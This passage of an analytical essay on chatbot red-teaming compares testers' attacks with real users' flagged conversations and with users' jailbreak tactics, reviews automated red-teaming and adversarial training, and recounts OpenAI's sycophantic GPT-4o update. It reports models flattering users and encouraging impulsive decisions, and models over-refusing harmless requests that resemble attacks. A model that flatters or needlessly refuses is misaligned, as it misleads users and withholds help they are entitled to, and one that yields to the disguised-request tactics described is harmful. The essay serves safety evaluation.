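An organiser could also assign strategies at random. The KAIST study of regional stereotypes offered strategy cards to people who got stuck. In the student study by Park and colleagues, suggestions spread attempts more evenly across a list of strategies. Assigned strategies would probably lower the success rate at first, since some would suit neither the tester nor the topic. Anthropic's researchers suggest combining a list of possible attacks with free exploration, because people may find types of attack that the list lacks.

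Rewards for novelty leave testers more freedom. At the 2024 DEF CON event, participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't describe, as the grand prize winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. This discouraged people from reporting documented weaknesses, but a flaw could be missing from the documentation even if ten other participants had found it. Participants could also use one strategy to find several new flaws. To encourage new strategies, an organiser would have to pay extra for approaches that nobody else had submitted.

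Such a bonus would create more work for the judges, who would have to compare every report with all the earlier ones. They would also have to limit the bonus to successful attacks, or testers might submit original attacks that achieve nothing, as automated attackers have done. Testers competing for the bonus might stop sharing ideas, which would reduce copying but also prevent them from building on each other's work.

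Changing the goals during an exercise can keep people from staying on one topic. Gray Swan released its 44 target behaviours in four waves, which gave contestants new goals, but they could still reuse a strategy that had worked in the previous wave.

Rotating testers, or limiting how much each one does, would reduce the influence of a few busy people. With a limit of 100 attacks each, Anthropic would have needed at least 390 crowdworkers instead of 324, and in practice many more, because most of its crowdworkers made far fewer than 100 attacks. New testers also need time to learn. An organiser can rotate the tasks instead, as Scale AI did when it gave a partly successful request to another red-teamer without revealing the first attempt.

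Of these exercises, only the student study compared the variety of attacks with and without its remedy, which was optional suggestions. None made that comparison for assigned strategies, bonuses or rotation. Until someone does, the best choice of remedy depends on why testers repeat themselves. If each tester has a favourite strategy, bringing in new testers makes sense. If everyone has learned the same tricks from the same websites, new testers from the same community will probably use them too, and the organiser would do better to assign unfamiliar strategies or pay for new ones.

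## Comparisons with the conversations of real users

Testers who use unfamiliar strategies may still apply them to subjects that ordinary users never raise. Critics who call red-teaming unrealistic can mean several things:

- the failures that testers find are rare in ordinary use;
- tests miss the failures that ordinary users run into;
- training a chatbot on testers' attacks doesn't make it safer in other conversations.

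Any of these could be true without the others. A chatbot might explain how to make a weapon only to a tester who has worked on it for an hour, while also giving thousands of tenants wrong advice about their leases. There is good evidence that tests miss many of the problems users complain about. The evidence on training is mixed, and hardly anyone has measured how often the failures testers find happen in real conversations.

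### What users complain about

In the STAR paper, Weidinger and colleagues compared four sets of dialogues: their own, those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, those from the 2023 DEF CON contest, and 2023 conversations in which users of a company's chatbot had flagged its behaviour as undesirable. They randomly sampled up to 4,000 dialogues from each set. One program converted each dialogue into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and another placed the dialogues on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into 20 clusters, a number fixed in advance, and reviewers labelled each one.

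The largest cluster of flagged dialogues concerns advice and recommendations. It contains 954 of the 3,165 flagged dialogues (30%), but only 20 of the 3,767 dialogues from Anthropic, 16 of the 3,883 from DEF CON and 52 of the 3,976 from STAR. The table shows this cluster and some others as shares of each set.

| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
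| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Maths | 2.2% | 0.2% | 9.2% | under 0.1% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
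| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Advice, software and images, and dialogues in which the chatbot couldn't respond together make up 49% of what users flagged, but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming set. Part of the gap exists because STAR's testers couldn't upload documents, so they couldn't see a chatbot misread one.

### Equally varied, but about other things

Two calculations show whether the testers' dialogues are less varied than users' complaints or just cover different subjects. Neither is in the paper, but both use its counts.

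The first measures overlap. For each cluster, take the smaller of the two sets' shares, then add up the results:

overlap = min(*a*₁, *b*₁) + min(*a*₂, *b*₂) + … + min(*a*₂₀, *b*₂₀)

where *a* and *b* are the two sets' shares of each cluster. Two sets that divide their dialogues among the clusters in the same way have an overlap of 1, and two with no cluster in common have an overlap of 0. Advice would add 0.30 to the total if testers had covered it as often as users complained about it. For DEF CON it adds 0.004.

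The other calculation is the effective number, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, applied here to clusters instead of strategies.

| Set | Overlap with flagged use | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.30 | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | 0.45 | 10.3 |
| STAR | 0.31 | 7.4 |
| Flagged by users | 1 | 7.3 |

By this measure, all three red-teaming sets are at least as varied as the complaints, but more than half of each set would have to move to other clusters to match the complaints. Testers would need to cover different subjects, and telling them to try a wider range wouldn't necessarily help.

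The same calculation gives a less expected result when applied to pairs of test sets. The overlap is 0.41 between Anthropic and STAR, 0.37 between Anthropic and DEF CON, and 0.34 between DEF CON and STAR. DEF CON's dialogues therefore resemble the complaints more than they resemble either of the other test sets. If testers everywhere were drawn to the same subjects, the three sets should be much more alike.

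The organisers' choices explain many of the differences. Three clusters about race, gender and hatred of demographic groups hold 51% of STAR's dialogues, because its organisers assigned those subjects. DEF CON's challenges included maths errors and credit card numbers, and maths and personal data make up 22% of its dialogues. Weidinger and colleagues treat the concentration on personal data as an accidental result of open-ended instructions, but the contest's challenges seem a likelier cause. They also argue that STAR's detailed instructions didn't make its dialogues cluster more than the others. Judging by the effective numbers, STAR's dialogues seem slightly more concentrated, though the difference from Anthropic's is small.

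### How far to trust the comparison

The clusters describe topics, so they can't show whether testers and users go about things in the same way.

The map also separates testers' subjects more finely than users'. About 79% of its dialogues come from red-teaming, so the program was more likely to divide up the subjects testers discuss. Race, gender and hate have three clusters, while all advice, from cooking to careers, may share one. The effective number of 7.3 for flagged dialogues is therefore probably too low. Advice might also overlap more with the tests if the map separated different kinds of advice.

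All four sets are old and involve different models, from 2022 to January 2024. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the models' writing styles may have affected the dialogues' positions on the map. Every flagged dialogue contains something a user disliked, while the test sets include failed attacks, so it would be fairer to compare the flagged dialogues only with attacks confirmed to have succeeded.

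The pattern hardly changes when the shares are recalculated without the two clusters about refusals and the inability to respond. The overlaps are then 0.31, 0.41 and 0.34. Refusals depend on how cautious a model is, so they could have distorted the comparison.

A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report how many of the flagged dialogues involved harm. Some users may have flagged faults such as a broken spreadsheet formula, which a team looking for hate speech shouldn't be expected to catch. STAR set out to test for social harms, so its testers can't be faulted for finding no coding errors. The comparison does show that developers can't use these exercises to judge how well a chatbot handles the requests that users most often complain about. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that none of the three fully overlaps with flagged use and that covering real-world failures needs more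 work.

### How rare are the failures that testers find?

Clusters about crime, malicious acts, and drugs and explosives contain 45% of Anthropic's red-team dialogues but under 4% of the dialogues that users flagged. This fits the claim that testers look for problems that seldom arise in real conversations, but flags are a poor measure of misuse. A person who asks for help with a fraud and gets it has no reason to flag the conversation. Users also can't flag faults they don't notice, and laypeople would have missed many of the errors that doctors found in ChatGPT's medical answers.

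A rare failure can also reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in spring 2025 that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week and a failure occurred in one conversation in a million, it would happen 500 times a week. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would have only a 1% chance of including the failure.

None of these studies counts how often the faults that red-teamers found recur in ordinary traffic, which would be a direct test. The closest is a NIST pilot that put the same applications through red-teaming and ordinary use, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning a meal around dietary restrictions, and planning a trip. Red-teamers tried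 to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting a forbidden ingredient into a recipe, while field testers in the same scenario tried to plan a meal that suited them.

NIST (2025) gives example results for three applications, one per scenario. The table shows annotators' scores for rule-breaking on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

| Scenario | Red-teaming | Field testing |
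|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| TV series without spoilers | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planning | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red-teamers got higher scores in every scenario, but field testers also encountered violations without trying to. The gap was smallest for trip planning, where a violation meant confidently giving false travel information, probably because chatbots can make such mistakes without being tricked. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so some of these scores may reflect needless refusals.

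The scores aren't failure rates, and NIST warns against comparing one scenario with another. Three applications are also too few to support a general conclusion. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) says that field testing should study regular use, but another NIST programme document more cautiously calls the setting "pseudo-real world conditions". The field testers had an assigned task and a questionnaire to fill in, and they didn't have to act on the answers, for example by eating a suggested meal.

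Unlike most red-teaming studies, the pilot included a questionnaire item on whether red-teamers had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario.

### When users do the attacking

Some users attack chatbots for their own reasons, so testing and ordinary use partly overlap. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were looking for the limits of language models and meant no harm. A developer that wants its tests to resemble real attacks can look for similar users in its conversation logs.

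In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) looked for users' tactics in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They started with single messages that a moderation program had flagged. They removed simple, direct requests and kept the messages that got a harmful reply from a lightly protected model, which left 16,854. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, such as adding a content warning or disguising a harmful request as a joke. They then used GPT-4 to search all the messages for those tactics and for new ones.

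The researchers found 105,438 uses of a tactic and grouped similar ones into 5,688 clusters. A sample of 500 attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers produced only 66 clusters.

Those two totals are not directly comparable, because the users' sample was 34 times as large. The average number of tactics per message is a better guide, and it was 6.3 for users and 1.8 for crowdworkers. A set of 666 well-known jailbreak templates contained 510 clusters, nearly eight times as many as a crowdworker sample of similar size. But Jiang and colleagues appear, from their description, to have removed direct requests only from the users' messages, which would raise the users' average. The crowdworkers also made their attacks before ChatGPT existed, mostly against models that were easy to jailbreak.

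The figure of 5,688 depends heavily on how GPT-4 described the tactics. The researchers found 35 through their own reading, and Inie and colleagues also found 35 through interviews, although the two groups drew their categories differently. It is safer to conclude that the crowdworkers' attacks lacked many of the tricks that users later tried than that users have thousands of separate strategies.

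These attacks are also a small part of what people do with chatbots. The 7,873 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M are less than 1% of its roughly one million conversations, though the true share of attacks must be higher because the researchers excluded direct requests and longer conversations.

Longer conversations show that users want things from a chatbot that a test designer might not list. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collected 609 dialogues with Luda, a Korean chatbot with the character of a female college student, from screenshots that users had posted on a fan forum. Human annotators labelled the purpose of each dialogue.

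| User's purpose | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| No test, just conversation | 300 |
| Testing the technology | 109 |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

Taming means training the chatbot to respond as the user likes, often sexually. A red-teamer with half an hour and a list of forbidden topics would probably not try it, because it depends on a relationship that the user builds over time. Choi and colleagues argue that makers of companion chatbots need different test data from makers of chatbots that book hotels.

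Users chose which conversations to post, so the forum can't show how common these purposes were among all of Luda's users. It probably attracted the strangest conversations, yet nearly half of the posted dialogues involved no test.

GPT-4 identified the purpose correctly in only 38% of the dialogues, and it was especially prone to mistake ordinary conversation for a test. The annotators also disagreed fairly often (their agreement was 0.60), and newer models would probably do better. Still, anyone who uses a model to count attacks in real conversations should first have people check a sample.

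### Ordinary requests with bad answers

Chatbots sometimes fail when no one is attacking them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to find such failures before a model is released. Most of the researchers were in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They argue that fixed lists of prompts are too short to catch rare failures, and that automated attackers find carefully tuned prompts that no real user would type. Their program instead searches for a category of messages, such as questions about the disadvantages of Paris that ask for a set number of points.

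1. The researchers collected 1.4 million messages from public datasets, mostly the first message of a conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described ten attributes of each, such as its topic, tone or format.
2. They trained one model to propose categories and another to write messages that fit a category. Both learned from the public data, so that the results would resemble what people really send.
3. The target model answers 16 messages from a category. A scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a given principle, for example that an assistant should not be sexist.
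4. The program looks for categories with higher scores. In one version it trains the model that proposes them. In the other, a language model works out what the worst-scoring messages have in common and turns that into a new category.
5. An optional filter gives the lowest score to any message that too openly asks for bad behaviour.

The filtered search found some odd failures. When users asked GPT-4.1-Mini about tools for surviving in prison, it recommended improvised weapons. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud to users who wanted business ideas for the grey market in cars, which is unofficial but legal. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about childhood memories of China as if they were its own. A tester told to "break" these models might never have asked such questions.

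Small details of a request could also combine in unexpected ways. Rahn and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 was much more likely to predict that AI would rule over humanity when a question about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for a list. They suspect that models learn such accidental associations from training on separate batches of data. Few human testers would think to vary language and format together, and trying every combination by hand would take far too long.

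The researchers compared their search with choosing categories at random, which they liken to simulating ordinary use. With the same budget of 102,400 messages, both versions of the search found worse failures than random choice did in every setting. For Llama and the principle against AI supremacy, the worst category found by random choice scored 2.9, while the two versions of the search reached 11.7 and 10.9.

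However, Rahn and colleagues ran that comparison without the filter, and they report that unfiltered searches often found messages resembling jailbreaks. The figures therefore show that the program is good at finding failures, but not that it finds the ones innocent users will meet. The evidence for that consists of examples the researchers chose because they were surprising.

The study also doesn't measure how many real messages fall into each category. The category about grey-market cars requires a minimalist style, short descriptions, a list format and exactly ten ideas. Very few people can have sent a message that meets all those conditions, though the failure might also occur when some are missing. A company could count the matching messages in its own logs and have people rate the replies.

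The categories might be useful to human testers too. They are in plain language, so an organiser could give one to a tester and ask for a normal conversation on that subject. The tester could ask a follow-up question about the insurance scheme, for example, and see whether the chatbot corrected itself. The program can't do this because it sends only one message at a time.

### An update that testers had doubts about

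The best-known flaw to reach users despite testing came in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update did well in the company's automated evaluations and that a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some staff who spent time talking to the model, however, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company relied on the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

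The account is good evidence that tests aimed at attackers can miss a serious problem in ordinary conversations. It is weaker evidence about red-teaming itself, because the staff were checking the model's manner, not trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI says it red-teams frontier models and risky new products, but doesn't mention red-teaming this update.

People noticed something that didn't show up in the metrics, though they didn't identify it as sycophancy. Their complaints were mostly about tone and style, which must have been hard to weigh against encouraging figures. The case became known because the doubts turned out to be justified. OpenAI doesn't report how often staff have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such warnings are.

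The users' reactions were misleading too. People liked the update in the trial, and OpenAI believes that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Real-user data can therefore be a poor standard for judging tests. People who enjoy flattery won't flag it, so sycophancy would be largely missing from a set of complaints like the one in the STAR paper.

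Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the missing test and the testers' remarks as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. It also quotes an OpenAI model designer who blamed unintended effects of the model's standing instructions. OpenAI first changed those instructions, then restored the old version of the model.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. One reason it gave was that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. A test that perfectly matched last year's conversations can therefore still miss a problem.

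### Training on testers' attacks

Developers use red-teaming data to train models as well as to test them. The best experiment on whether training on such data helps with ordinary requests predates ChatGPT and concerns reading comprehension. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some workers to write questions that would fool a model, BERT or ELECTRA, and the others to write questions without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model got another $0.15 for each success.

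The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The table shows the percentage of answers from one of these models, RoBERTa, that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Training questions | Score on questions that fooled BERT | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Random sample of those meant to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% |
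| Written without a model | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Training on successful attacks made RoBERTa better at resisting similar attacks and worse at ordinary questions. The attack-trained RoBERTa also did 6 to 9 percentage points better than the model with ordinary training on three sets of trick questions from earlier research. But on 12 collections of questions from other sources, models trained on attacks typically did worse.

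Most of the 6.5-point drop on ordinary questions came from training only on successful attacks. Training on the random sample, which also included failed attempts, gave scores 4.6 points higher and kept most of the improvement against attacks. The training sets ranked in the same order on ordinary questions for BERT and ELECTRA, though results varied more between runs. Developers who train on red-teaming data may therefore do better to include failed attempts.

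The experiment used questions about Wikipedia, which are very different from conversations about self-harm or fraud, and its models were tiny by current standards. Kaushik and colleagues also cite an earlier study of offensive-language detection, in which models trained on repeated rounds of adversarial data were harder for people to fool than models trained on standard data. The experiment is a good reason to check for side effects, but it doesn't show how large they would be in a modern chatbot.

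To test the idea on chatbots, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, on general conversations with various kinds of safety data added. They measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. For the attacks in the second column of results, a language model rewrote harmful requests using tactics from real users' messages.

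| Safety data in training | Success of known jailbreak templates | Success of attacks using users' tactics | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Existing public collections | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| New data, direct requests only | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| New data, harmful requests only | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| New data, all four types | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

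The public collections included Anthropic's red-teaming data and some of the known templates. Training on them gave good protection against those templates but hardly any against real users' tactics. On plain harmful requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. Testing with only the known templates would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

The new data contained direct and disguised requests, each in harmful and harmless versions. After training on all four types, the model resisted both kinds of attack, as well as 97% of the HarmBench requests. Fixes can therefore carry over to attacks that weren't in the training data. However, the 1.7% figure probably overstates the model's resistance, because the same method produced the attacks behind that figure and the training data. Some of the new data's advantage over the public collections may also be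 due to its size of 200,000 examples. GPT-5.6 resisted old contest attacks after training on attacks generated by software, which also suggests that fixes can carry over.

The refusals matter most for ordinary users. When the new data contained only harmful requests, the model learned to reject more than half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. Red-teaming exercises mainly produce attacks, so a developer who trains on their results alone could easily cause this problem. Users would notice it, since the two clusters about refusals and the inability to respond hold 16% of the dialogues that users flagged in the STAR comparison. Adding harmless examples reduced the refusals to 1.6% and only slightly weakened protection against users' tactics.

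### When a test can ignore ordinary use

Red-teamers can reply that they are looking for the worst a chatbot will do, so their conversations don't need to resemble average ones. This is a good answer when the danger is a determined attacker. Someone who wants help with a serious crime will keep looking for a weakness, so the developer needs to know whether one exists, even if few other users would find it.

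The answer also holds when a single failure could do great harm. Suppose a chatbot gives usable instructions for a dangerous poison in one conversation in ten million. With 500 million conversations a week, it would give out 50 sets of instructions a week, and a developer would be right to treat this as more urgent than bad restaurant recommendations in 1% of conversations.

A test of worst cases still has to resemble what real attackers do. A chatbot that resists most attacks written by crowdworkers in 2022 may still fail when a user combines six tricks in one message. The organisers need to keep collecting new attacks, from logs if they have access to them and otherwise from public forums.

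This argument is much weaker when the person at risk is the user. Weidinger and colleagues point out that testers can look for harmful replies to innocent requests as well as for ways to misuse a model. A teenager who hints at suicide isn't attacking the chatbot, and the worst reply to that teenager may be worse than anything a tester gets by begging and threatening. Someone has to talk to the chatbot as the teenager would to find that reply. The clinicians' cases in the study by Mock and colleagues did this, and the resulting tests were both realistic and severe.

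The reply also doesn't justify presenting red-teaming results as evidence that a chatbot is safe for the public. An exercise with almost no dialogues about advice can't support that claim, even if every attack failed. Some failures also matter to neither attackers nor ordinary users. For example, if a tester needs 30 messages to extract a mild insult, anyone else is unlikely to see it.

A developer could cover both kinds of risk with instructions like STAR's. It would give some testers subjects from flagged conversations and ask them to behave like ordinary users, and it would assign others severe harms to elicit, with no limits on trickery. The developer should report the two failure rates separately, because an average wouldn't describe either group. It would also need to sample conversations that nobody flagged, since users don't complain about flattery they enjoy or medical errors they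 can't recognise.
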